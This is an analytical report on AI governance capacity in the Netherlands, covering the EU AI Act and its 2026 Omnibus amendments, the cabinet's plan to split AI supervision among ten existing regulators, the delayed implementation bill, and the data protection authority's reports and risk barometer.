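# AI governance capacity in the Netherlands: institutions, expertise and frontier AI policy

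## Frontier AI, the EU AI Act and the Dutch state

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and having the knowledge to do it well. In the Netherlands, ministries, independent regulators, parliament, the courts and outside experts share this work within a European framework. The EU AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the most capable AI models. It leaves most applications of AI, from exam scoring to benefit checks, to national regulators.

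The Dutch state therefore has little formal say over the models themselves, but Dutch hospitals, banks and ministries use products that run on them. If such a model made a cyberattack easier, the Dutch authorities would have to deal with the damage, whoever supervised the developer. People in and around the Dutch government disagree about how well the state could do this and what it should build first.

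### Models, systems and systemic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can stop being frontier AI within a year because competitors release better ones.

Under the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems and applications. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so by that wording a model that exists only inside a laboratory does not yet qualify, however capable it is.

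According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an AI model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. This distinction largely determines which authority is in charge.

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because of what it calls systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as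 a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. In a question-and-answer document, the European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

A model can enter this class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. First, technical tools and benchmarks may show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Second, the Commission may decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts.

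A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip that performed 10^15 of them every second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before anyone has tested the model. But compute is only a crude measure of what a model can do, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it. The Act therefore obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. Until the Commission does so, a model can stay above 10^25 long after better ones have overtaken it, so the legal class of models with systemic risk can be considerably wider than frontier AI.

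### Who supervises what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. In law, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, confirm that the Commission has exclusive competence over these models. The regulation amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026.

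National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, supervise most of the rest. Their work follows the Act's tiers of risk:

- **Prohibited practices**, such as manipulative AI or the untargeted scraping of facial images.
- **High-risk systems**, which must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, risk management and human oversight. Some are safety components of products like lifts or medical devices. Others fall under one of eight sensitive areas, among them education, employment and essential services.
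- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine.

Everything else carries no obligations. When the Commission prepared its original proposal, it estimated that this remainder would be 85% of AI systems.

The AI Office in Brussels supervises some AI systems as well as general-purpose models. It has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same undertaking, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus added the provision on companies in the same undertaking. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of system built on a company's own model, including those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and those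 that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

Three examples show how supervision is divided. If a company trains a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. If a Dutch software firm licenses the same model and builds a tool that screens job applications, the national authority supervises the tool. If a Dutch employer uses the first company's chatbot to rank candidates, supervision of the employer's conduct is national, because the employer is a "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system) outside the provider's undertaking. The Commission supervises the underlying model in all three cases.

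The cabinet has proposed ten existing regulators for the Dutch share of this work. State secretary Willemijn Aerdts set out the plan in a letter to parliament on 20 April 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026). The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, would oversee most of the high-risk areas and nearly all the prohibitions. The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, would be the national contact point. The AP and the RDI would together coordinate the other eight regulators.

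### The timetable after the Omnibus

The AI Act applies in stages. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the dates of several stages. The dates below come from the amended law, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Commission's FAQ.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, definitions and provisions on AI literacy apply |
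| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply; member states' deadline for designating authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply; enforcement starts for models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans apply to AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | The Act applies to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
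| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply in the eight sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The delay applies to high-risk systems, whose rules were originally due in August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The date for model providers' duties did not change. The Commission can therefore already enforce the rules for frontier AI, while the largest part of the national regulators' work is more than a year away.

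The last date in the table, a late deadline for public authorities, matters especially in the Netherlands because the country's worst experience with algorithms came from its own government. A high-risk system already in use when the new rules start is normally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

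Dutch law is behind schedule as well. National regulators will get their AI Act powers from an implementation bill, the Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening, which the government opened for public comment until 1 June 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels*. The bill then goes through revision, advice from the Council of State (the government's highest legal adviser) and votes in both chambers of parliament. The cabinet acknowledged in its April letter that the law would probably arrive later than the Act requires, and said it had accepted this to design the supervision carefully. Companies must obey the Act in the meantime, because an EU regulation applies directly. Until the bill becomes law, however, the designated authorities lack the formal task of supervising compliance and the powers to do so.

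### Ministries, regulators and parliament

No single ministry runs Dutch AI policy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 2024 the ministries of economic affairs, the interior and justice were jointly responsible for government-wide AI policy. The digitalisation side of the interior ministry coordinated digital policy among the ministries and oversaw the public sector's own use of AI. The foreign ministry coordinated Dutch positions in the EU and in global forums.

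The coordinating role has since moved from the interior ministry to the economic affairs ministry. In 2025 digitalisation still belonged to a state secretary at the interior ministry, whose title also covered recovery in the gas-extraction province of Groningen and relations within the Kingdom, under the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). A state secretary is a junior minister who answers to parliament for her own portfolio. When the cabinet of prime minister Rob Jetten took office on 23 February 2026, Aerdts took over digitalisation at economic affairs as state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty. Aerdts, a member of the liberal party D66, had sat in the Senate and taught at Leiden University's Institute of Security and Global Affairs, according to the Government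 of the Netherlands' *Willemijn Aerdts*.

Her portfolio is wide. The task list in the Eerste Kamer's *Willemijn Aerdts* runs to at least a dozen entries, among them telecoms, digital government, open data, digital wallets and European and international digital policy. Rules for AI and algorithms are part of one entry. She coordinates digital policy across government, but coordinating is weaker than commanding, and other ministers keep their own files:

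- **Interior** has its own state secretary, Van der Burg, for Kingdom relations and the effectiveness of government.
- **Justice and security** shares responsibility for AI policy and for its legal side, including a check of the implementation bill.
- **Foreign affairs** handles AI diplomacy, which overlaps with Aerdts's international tasks.
- **Defence** is responsible for military AI and the military intelligence service. The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

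The ministries of finance, social affairs, health and infrastructure also have a stake, since AI is used in the sectors they oversee. Aerdts sent the April letter on behalf of these four and the interior and justice ministries. Foreign affairs and defence were not co-senders, which is understandable for a letter about domestic supervision. But advanced models also raise security and diplomatic questions, on which a different group of ministries has to agree.

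A file can stall when a portfolio moves between ministries. In December 2025 the Senate's digitalisation committee sent the interior ministry written questions about the tax authority's switch to Microsoft 365. The committee later had to ask what had happened to its letter, learned that it had gone to economic affairs with the change of cabinet, and wrote to Aerdts on 22 April 2026 (Eerste Kamer, *De beantwoording van schriftelijke vragen inzake de overstap van de Belastingdienst*, 2026). One mislaid letter proves little about AI policy.

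Some regulators are more independent of ministers than others. The RDI is a government inspectorate within Aerdts's portfolio. The AP is independent under European data protection law, so no minister can tell it whom to investigate, and Aerdts is only the contact point for its work on algorithms. Both must act independently when they enforce the AI Act. Ministers still have considerable influence over them, because the cabinet drafts the law that sets their tasks and proposes their budgets. The regulators also influence the cabinet, which asked the AP and the RDI how to organise AI supervision and adopted most of their advice.

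Parliament legislates, approves budgets and questions ministers. The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) can amend bills, while the Senate (Eerste Kamer) can only accept or reject them. The House has a standing committee that covers digital affairs across the ministries. On 18 June 2026 it examined the digital parts of three ministries' annual reports in one sitting, with Aerdts, Van der Burg and justice minister Van Weel, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026). The House can also pass motions, which do not bind the cabinet, but ministers have to report on what they did with them. The overview of motions in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) has a separate heading for data, AI and algorithms.

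### The childcare benefits scandal and SyRI

Dutch politicians became concerned with AI because of failures in their own administration. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefit as fraudsters. It often reclaimed the full amount over small errors, leaving many families in severe debt. Harsh legislation and the officials and judges who applied it strictly caused much of the harm. But the tax authority also used a model that scored applications for risk, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the AP found this processing unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

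SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a separate case, combined personal data from several public bodies, including data on work, benefits, taxes and housing, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil society organisations sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the people whose data went into it nor the court could check how it worked. The court also pointed to the danger of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

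After these two cases, Dutch AI policy concentrated on discrimination, transparency and the government's own algorithms. In 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses, and in 2023 the AP set up a directorate to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The directorate later advised the cabinet on the AI Act, together with the RDI.

Because of this history, the Netherlands has officials, lawyers and researchers who know how a risk score can go wrong in a benefits office, but they have had much less reason to learn whether a new model can help someone break into a power grid. Both kinds of work require people who can examine a system without relying on its maker's assurances, but they differ in the tests, computing power and security clearances they need. The developers of frontier models are also companies, mostly foreign, over which Dutch courts and ministries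 have far less power than they have over the tax authority.

### Five components of capacity, four positions

Governance capacity, as used here, has five components. The first is the legal authority to demand information, inspect, fine or take a product off the market. The second is technical expertise, meaning people who can judge what a model can do and whether a developer's safety claims are sound. The third is access to models, which for serious testing usually means more than the public version with its safeguards on. The fourth is money and staff. The fifth is the ability to coordinate within the state and to influence decisions elsewhere, above all in Brussels.

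Powers, expertise and access cannot make up for one another. A regulator with powers but no experts can demand technical files but cannot assess them. Experts without access have to rely on what companies publish about themselves. Funding is also limited. Aerdts told the House in September 2026 that the ambitions of the national digitalisation strategy had to be lowered because there was no extra funding (van Trigt, 2026, *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen*).

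The cabinet's latest overall plan is the AI vision of 6 November 2026, which combines wider use of AI, access to advanced technology and protection of public values. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), the cabinet is still examining whether to set up a Dutch AI safety institute, a public body that would help to spot new risks in time. The vision also comes with €120 million for a European AI project, available from 2027, as IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reported.

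Four groups disagree about what the Dutch state should do first. The government plans to let existing regulators supervise AI in the sectors they already know, with the AP and the RDI coordinating. The regulators argue that this supervision needs money and legal powers soon, before the state takes on anything more ambitious. Advocates of a Dutch AI safety institute argue that the state first needs people who can test advanced models and warn ministers about them. A fourth group would start by building European and Dutch AI capability, because it thinks a country that depends on foreign companies for the technology will have little say over how they run it.

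## The government's plan: ten existing regulators supervise AI in use

The draft implementation bill of 20 April 2026 would make ten existing regulators responsible for supervising AI in use and give them most of the powers they need. The cabinet does not want a new authority for AI.

The plan started with the regulators. At the cabinet's request, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) consulted their fellow regulators and wrote three advisory letters, in November 2023, May 2024 and November 2024. The last, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), reached the ministers nine months before the EU deadline for designating authorities. The cabinet published its draft more than eight months after that deadline.

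### The cabinet's case

Aerdts's main reason for using existing regulators, given in her April letter to the House (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2026), is that they already have sector knowledge and powers. The labour inspectorate, for example, knows how lifts fail, which largely determines whether an AI component makes one dangerous. A new AI authority would have to learn this. Banks, hospitals and machine builders would also keep their current regulators.

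Several regulators can act against algorithms under older laws. The ACM, the consumer and competition authority, can intervene when a company uses an algorithm to mislead consumers. The RDI can intervene when an algorithm affects the stability of telecom networks, and the AP can when an algorithm processes personal data unlawfully. Those laws would still apply if a new AI authority were set up, so many companies would have one more regulator.

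For products and financial institutions, the Act assigns supervision to the existing regulators. A member state may deviate from this if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to. Where no existing regulator fits well, as with AI in schools or in hiring, the cabinet chose the AP in nearly all cases. The alternative was to widen the legal remit of several inspectorates and have each build its own expertise in AI and market surveillance.

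The draft also adds very little to what companies must do under the Act. Most of it designates authorities, gives them powers or adapts older laws. One of its few duties for companies is to keep technical documentation available after a bankruptcy, which carries out an instruction in the Act. In Rijksoverheid's announcement, Aerdts argued that people must be able to trust AI before the country can benefit from it, and that strong supervision can still leave room for innovation.

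The argument from familiarity holds for a bank or a maker of medical devices, but not for a school that grades exams with AI, which knows the education inspectorate and would now have to deal with the AP. The argument from speed is stronger, because a new authority would need a founding law, a board and staff before it could open its first case, and the Netherlands is already late.

### The ten authorities

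The table combines the April letter with the draft bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*. Both predate the Omnibus, and the cabinet promised to work the Omnibus changes into the bill where necessary and possible.

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP (data protection authority) | Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and essential services, emergency services and triage, law enforcement, migration and border control, democratic processes; credit scoring and insurance pricing outside the financial sector; nearly all prohibitions; most transparency duties |
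| RDI (digital infrastructure inspectorate) | Part of critical infrastructure; radio equipment |
| ILT (environment and transport inspectorate) | Part of critical infrastructure; recreational craft; cableways |
| AFM (financial markets authority) | Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance by financial institutions; bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, for the same institutions; their transparency duties |
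| DNB (central bank) | Credit scoring and insurance pricing by financial institutions, alongside the AFM |
| NVWA (food and consumer product safety authority) | Toys and gas appliances; machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| NLA (labour inspectorate) | Lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres; machines and protective equipment for professional use |
| IGJ (health and youth care inspectorate) | Medical devices, including those for laboratory diagnosis |
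| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI in the courts, including the Supreme Court and the procurator general's own office |
| President of the Council of State's administrative law division | AI in that division, which hears appeals against government decisions |

Some summaries give a lower number. Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act* counts eight, which matches the table without the two judicial officers. The regulators are easy to miscount in the bill because its main list has only seven names. That list names the ministers of economic affairs and infrastructure instead of the RDI and the ILT, which belong to their ministries and act on their behalf. It omits the NVWA, the NLA and the IGJ because their powers come through product laws that a later chapter of the bill amends, such as the Commodities Act (Warenwet).

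The letter and the draft, published on the same day, differ slightly on DNB's role. In the letter, DNB shares supervision of financial institutions' transparency duties but not of the prohibitions. The draft reverses this. The minister can narrow the division between the AP, the AFM and DNB by ministerial order, so this may be a drafting error that the next version corrects.

Unlike the other regulators, the two judicial officers would each supervise AI in their own institution, without the bill's powers to inspect, issue orders or impose fines. The cabinet chose this arrangement because the Act forbids supervision that affects the independence of the courts. The drawback is that a litigant who suspects a court is using a faulty AI system would depend on the judiciary to correct itself.

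### What inspectors could do

The other regulators would get considerable powers. Their inspectors could obtain an AI system under a false name to see what an ordinary customer gets. Afterwards they would have to record which false details they gave and what they found. With permission from an examining magistrate, they could enter a home without the resident's consent.

If a system posed a serious risk and no other effective means existed, the regulator could order anyone able to do so to remove online content, restrict access to it or show users a warning. This too would require a magistrate's permission, and the order could not lead to blocking or filtering of internet traffic. Regulators could also charge companies for the costs of supervision. Fines could reach the Act's maximums, which are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices,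 and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For AI in regulated products, the powers come mainly from the amended product laws, and the same maximum fines apply to most breaches.

### A separate AI seat on the AP's board

The AP would become the largest AI regulator while remaining the privacy regulator, and the cabinet wants to keep the two roles separate. Under the draft, one board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and the board could take a decision under the Act only if that member voted for it. The AP would also have to separate its AI staff from the staff who work on its other tasks, except for shared support services.

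The apparent purpose is to keep AI supervision from becoming a branch of privacy law. An emergency service's triage system can handle personal data lawfully and still give an urgent patient too low a priority. Someone at the AP has to take such errors as seriously as privacy violations.

The AI member would have a veto but could not decide alone. If the other board members wanted to fine a company under the AI Act and the AI member disagreed, the AP could not impose the fine, though it could still act under privacy law where that applied. Such a split could leave the regulator with two views of the same AI system.

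After consulting the justice minister, the minister of economic affairs could also adopt policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on the sandbox and on cooperation. This power would not cover the enforcement chapter or the AP's tasks for high-risk AI in the areas where the Act demands extra independence, such as law enforcement and migration.

### Coordination, certification and the sandbox

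The RDI would be the contact point for questions about AI supervision from the Commission and from anyone in the Netherlands. As coordinators, the RDI and the AP would promote consistent application of the Act and help the other eight regulators acquire knowledge and technical facilities. For instance, they could build one testing facility and share it with the others.

All the national authorities would have to agree on a cooperation protocol and publish it in the government gazette. The protocol would have to include agreements on interpreting the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. But the coordination chapter does not let the AP or the RDI overrule another regulator or assign a disputed case.

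Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body before they can go on the market. A notifying authority decides which bodies may issue one. For regulated products, the existing notifying authorities would keep this task. Most are ministers, whose inspectorates carry it out.

Of the eight sensitive areas, only biometrics involves outside certification. Providers in the other seven judge for themselves whether their systems comply. For biometrics, the minister of economic affairs would be the notifying authority, and RDI officials would do the assessments. The Act makes the market surveillance authority responsible for certifying biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. In the Netherlands that would be the AP, which would later supervise the same systems.

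The regulators would also jointly run one regulatory sandbox, which would work much like an advice desk. A company developing an AI system can ask how to comply with the Act and get legal and technical guidance. The sandbox provides no computing power or data, and the regulators cannot suspend any rules. They may limit the number of places and refuse applications once those are filled. If a company wants to reuse personal data in the sandbox, the AP advises on whether it meets the Act's conditions for doing so.

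### Where the bill departs from the regulators' advice

In November 2024 the AP and the RDI argued that not every sector regulator could be equipped to supervise AI systems all the way from developer to user. They therefore proposed that only the AP, the RDI, the ILT, the AFM and DNB supervise the sensitive areas and the prohibitions. The cabinet accepted this and added the two judicial officers. It also followed the regulators' advice to concentrate supervision of the transparency duties at the AP, since many of the systems concerned, such as image generators, fall outside the high-risk areas.

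The draft bill offers less than the regulators asked for on products that fall under more than one regulator. Their letter gives the example of machines for professional use, which fall under the labour inspectorate. If the AI in such a machine fails and makes food unsafe, the food safety authority has an interest as well, and the regulators could not yet tell which of them would be responsible. They wanted the RDI to take up cases that did not fit within one product domain, and to have the legal authority to do so. The draft's coordination chapter does not provide for this.

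The draft also provides less for cooperation with regulators outside the ten, such as the ACM and the education inspectorate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur considered these regulators indispensable and asked for a broad legal basis for agreements with them on joint priorities, information and overlapping powers. The draft's required protocol covers the AI Act authorities, with a separate arrangement for bodies that protect fundamental rights. Other regulators could exchange information with these authorities if a ministerial order named both sides and the exchange was necessary for their work. The education inspectorate could then warn the AP about a faulty exam system, but the two would have no duty to agree on who investigates the school.

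The regulators said they could take on new tasks only with enough money and staff. The cabinet has left open whether they will get extra funds or must cover the work from existing budgets. The AP's budget is due to fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million (Monterie, 2026, *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*).

### Objections in parliament

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) collects questions to Aerdts from the governing parties D66, VVD and CDA, the left-wing PRO and the right-wing JA21. It contains no replies from Aerdts, but her letter and the draft bill already answer some of the questions.

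The VVD objected that the cabinet had explained how it divided supervision among ten authorities, but not why. This is true of the passage the party cited, but the cabinet gives reasons elsewhere in the letter, mainly that it wants to use existing powers and avoid having several regulators supervise the same product. It is unclear whether these reasons justify ten authorities, since the letter does not compare the plan with a single AI regulator on cost, speed or quality.

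D66, the CDA and JA21 worried that the regulators would interpret the same law differently. The protocol is the cabinet's main safeguard against this. D66 suggested joint guidelines and supervisory agendas, which the draft's coordination chapter would leave the AP and the RDI free to draw up. JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could force the other regulators to coordinate, but the draft gives them no such power. A power to overrule would be hard to combine with the independence of regulators such as DNB, so the cabinet had a reason to leave it out, but without it the system will depend on goodwill when regulators disagree.

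JA21 also asked who would lead when regulators' responsibilities overlap, for example when one application affects privacy, working conditions and health care. The draft partly settles this by allowing the minister to issue a ministerial order that divides companies among the AP, the AFM and DNB, and types of critical infrastructure between the RDI and the ILT. For other combinations, the regulators would have to agree among themselves. A company could then face two investigations into one system, or wait while each regulator expected the other to act.

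Several parties criticised the delay. PRO saw a pattern of late digital legislation, and the CDA asked how companies and citizens could have legal certainty in the meantime. The VVD asked about the risk of an infringement procedure, which the Commission can start against any member state that misses an EU deadline. The cabinet replied that the plan needed careful design and that the Omnibus would probably postpone some of the rules, which it then did.

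The VVD also asked why the cabinet wanted only one sandbox, whether it would be ready by August 2026, the Act's deadline when the letter appeared, and whether the whole country could legally become a sandbox. That last idea would achieve little, because the regulators cannot suspend any rules in the sandbox.

### The bill's progress and the enforcement gap

Laws that implement EU legislation do not require a public consultation, but the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering thought one desirable because of public interest in AI. At the same time, the intended supervisors had to examine whether they could carry out and enforce the law. The justice ministry was to check its legal quality, and the AP was to give its own advice on the text. Two other bodies were to assess the regulatory burden and the effects on the courts.

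The directorate-general planned to send a revised bill to the council of ministers around the summer and then to the Council of State. As of early October 2026, the latest confirmed stage is the end of the consultation on 1 June. The cabinet will submit the bill to the House only once its costs are fully covered. PRO asked whether that meant the regulators would get all the extra funds they need.

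Until the law takes effect, Dutch regulators cannot enforce the AI Act itself and have to rely on their older powers. The AP's powers are quite broad. It can act against an algorithm that processes personal data in a way that violates fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

The gap is therefore largest where an AI system breaks the Act without breaking an older law. Manipulative AI often uses personal data, but when it does not, the AP has no basis to intervene. The gap also affects cases such as a municipal chatbot that does not tell residents they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot's supplier licensed the underlying model from another company, the case falls to the national regulator, but no Dutch authority can yet impose an AI Act fine. The same gap will affect the bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material if the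 draft law is not in force on 2 December 2026. The draft already assigns supervision of the whole chapter on prohibitions, so these bans would not need a separate designation.

The cabinet still has time to get the law in place for high-risk systems, because the rules for the eight sensitive areas do not start until December 2027. If the law takes effect before then, the delay will have done little to reduce the regulators' formal power over high-risk AI, although they also need time to recruit and train people before the first cases arrive. If the law takes effect later, employers, schools and benefits offices will, until then, have legal duties that no Dutch regulator can enforce under the Act.

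## The regulators' case: fund and speed up supervision first

The AP sees the late implementation bill as a problem, and it also wants money to find and stop harmful uses of AI that are already common. PRO and the Consumentenbond, a consumer association, share its concern about funding, and digital rights groups want a regulator that acts firmly for citizens.

### Harm from AI already in use

In October 2026 the AP reported on a sample of 29 debt collection agencies. The agencies use algorithms and AI to search the internet and public registers for debtors' bank and contact details and social media activity, and to estimate the chance of collecting the debt. Some left decisions entirely to a computer, according to Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), although European privacy law generally forbids this when a decision has serious consequences. Agencies often did not know which rules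 applied, so the AP thought unlawful automated decisions were probably already happening on a large scale.

The industry association NVI agreed that a person should review such decisions, but could not say whether the sample reflected what its members do. The sample of 29 agencies is enough to show that the practice exists, but it is weaker evidence of how common it is.

Recruitment is another example. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) report *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how some employers use online games to filter applicants before anyone reads their letters. Outsiders cannot tell how some of these tests predict who will do the job well. In one kind of assessment, the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate, who then has little chance of contesting them. The AP also found little public information about which employers use which systems.

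The AP has also warned that criminals use AI to write more convincing phishing emails, and it counted 1,742 account takeovers in 2025, up from 607 a year earlier, as Metro's *AI vergroot gevaren van phishing en cyberaanvallen, waarschuwt AP* (2026) reported. The count does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from AI.

In a study the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five respondents did not know they had a right to human intervention when a computer makes an important decision about them (as reported in PPC Land, *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*, 2026). Many victims will therefore never complain, and the regulator needs more staff to look for those cases itself.

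In its vision on generative AI, the AP also accepted that developers usually test their models extensively before release, but argued that no test fully imitates real use, where risks and incidents appear (Security.NL's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens bezorgd over te snelle inzet van generatieve AI*). If that is right, the state needs supervisors of AI in use however good the testing of frontier models becomes. But these supervisors may discover a dangerous capability only after the model is on the market, which is too late if the first misuse is serious.

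The AP can already use privacy law against many unsafe and discriminatory algorithms, including the debt collectors' automated decisions. Its warning that nothing could currently be done about such algorithms, which the news agency ANP reported in March 2026, therefore goes too far (Welingelichte Kringen's *Kabinet moet haast maken met regels voor AI, zegt waakhond AP*). Where privacy law applies, more inspectors would help sooner than a new law.

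### The algorithm directorate and its report

The AP's algorithm coordination directorate, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes, looks for risks that cut across sectors. It also promotes cooperation among regulators and works with them on guidance and shared interpretations of the rules. Government funding started at €1 million in 2023, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer.

The directorate's main publication is a report on AI and algorithms that appears about every six months. Each edition describes recent developments, rates how well the country is managing them and examines a few subjects in depth. The sixth edition, dated February 2026, has chapters on recruitment and on systemic risks. The AP uses "systemic risk" more broadly than the AI Act does, to mean failures that spread through organisations or systems that depend on one another. Its examples include algorithmic trading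 and cyberattacks.

The report has no legal force, and the cabinet can take months to respond. The fourth edition came out on 12 February 2025. In April, a House committee asked for a response, which the interior ministry sent on 21 August (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

### Why the barometer stood at red

The press calls the ratings in the report the AI impact barometer. They measure how well the Netherlands controls the risks of AI, including whether regulators have powers and whether organisations learn from incidents. They do not measure how much harm AI causes.

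The AP rates nine "pillars" on a four-step scale: on course, needs attention, needs more attention, and insufficient progress. The sixth edition compared its new ratings with those of summer 2025.

| Pillar | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on the development of the technology | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
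| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable technical standards | Needs more attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Knowledge of incidents and lessons from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
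| Governance, risk management and auditing | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |

The IT news site Techzine reported in March 2026 that the barometer as a whole was red. ANP was more precise and counted four red lights out of nine, up from two. The report itself uses dark purple for its lowest rating.

The rating for supervisory powers fell fastest. In February 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still rated them on course in the fourth edition of its *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). A year later it gave them the lowest rating, because the Netherlands had missed the deadline for appointing its regulators and the Commission had proposed changing the Act.

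Technical standards are supposed to show companies how to meet the Act's requirements. About ten are expected, but only the one for quality management had advanced far enough for a consultation in autumn 2026.

Registration lags because it is barely compulsory, so the public can look up only some of the algorithms in use. Some organisations also register AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which face less strict rules. Joost van der Burgt, who leads AI supervision at the AP, told ANP that this might be unintentional or an attempt to avoid attention.

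Incidents often stay hidden as well, and organisations are doing too little to prepare for the time when they must report them.

The barometer is a useful list of problems, but it is the AP's own judgement, and the AP has an interest in the result. When the AP gives supervisory powers the lowest rating, it is also criticising the cabinet for not giving it those powers. That rating is easy to check because the law does not exist yet, but it is much harder to check whether organisations learn too little from incidents that nobody outside them knows about.

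A larger budget for the AP would do most for guidance and investigations. It would not turn all four lights green, because European standards bodies write the technical standards, and the cabinet and parliament would have to make registration compulsory for public organisations, which the AP wants to happen soon.

As of early November 2026, the sixth edition is the latest known, although a seventh would normally have come out in the summer.

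### General-purpose models and agents

In the sixth edition, the AP noted that new models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI did better on standard tests than their predecessors, but that progress on "hallucination" (confidently giving unreliable answers) was inconsistent. It also saw a shift towards open models that people can run on their own computers. Such models make users less dependent on a few companies, but also make it easier to use powerful AI for dangerous purposes.

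The AP devoted more space to agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks such as operating a browser or making a payment. A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong answer, whereas an agent might delete files or send money to the wrong person. When several agents work together, the combined system can do something nobody intended even if each agent stays within its limits. The AP therefore wants organisations to examine how the combined system behaves as well. It advises limiting an agent to one specific task and restricting its access to data.

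In February 2026 the AP also warned about the security of OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that was quickly becoming popular. The government referred to this warning when answering parliamentary questions about AI assistants (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The AP can thus draw ministers' attention to a new technology before it has any AI Act powers.

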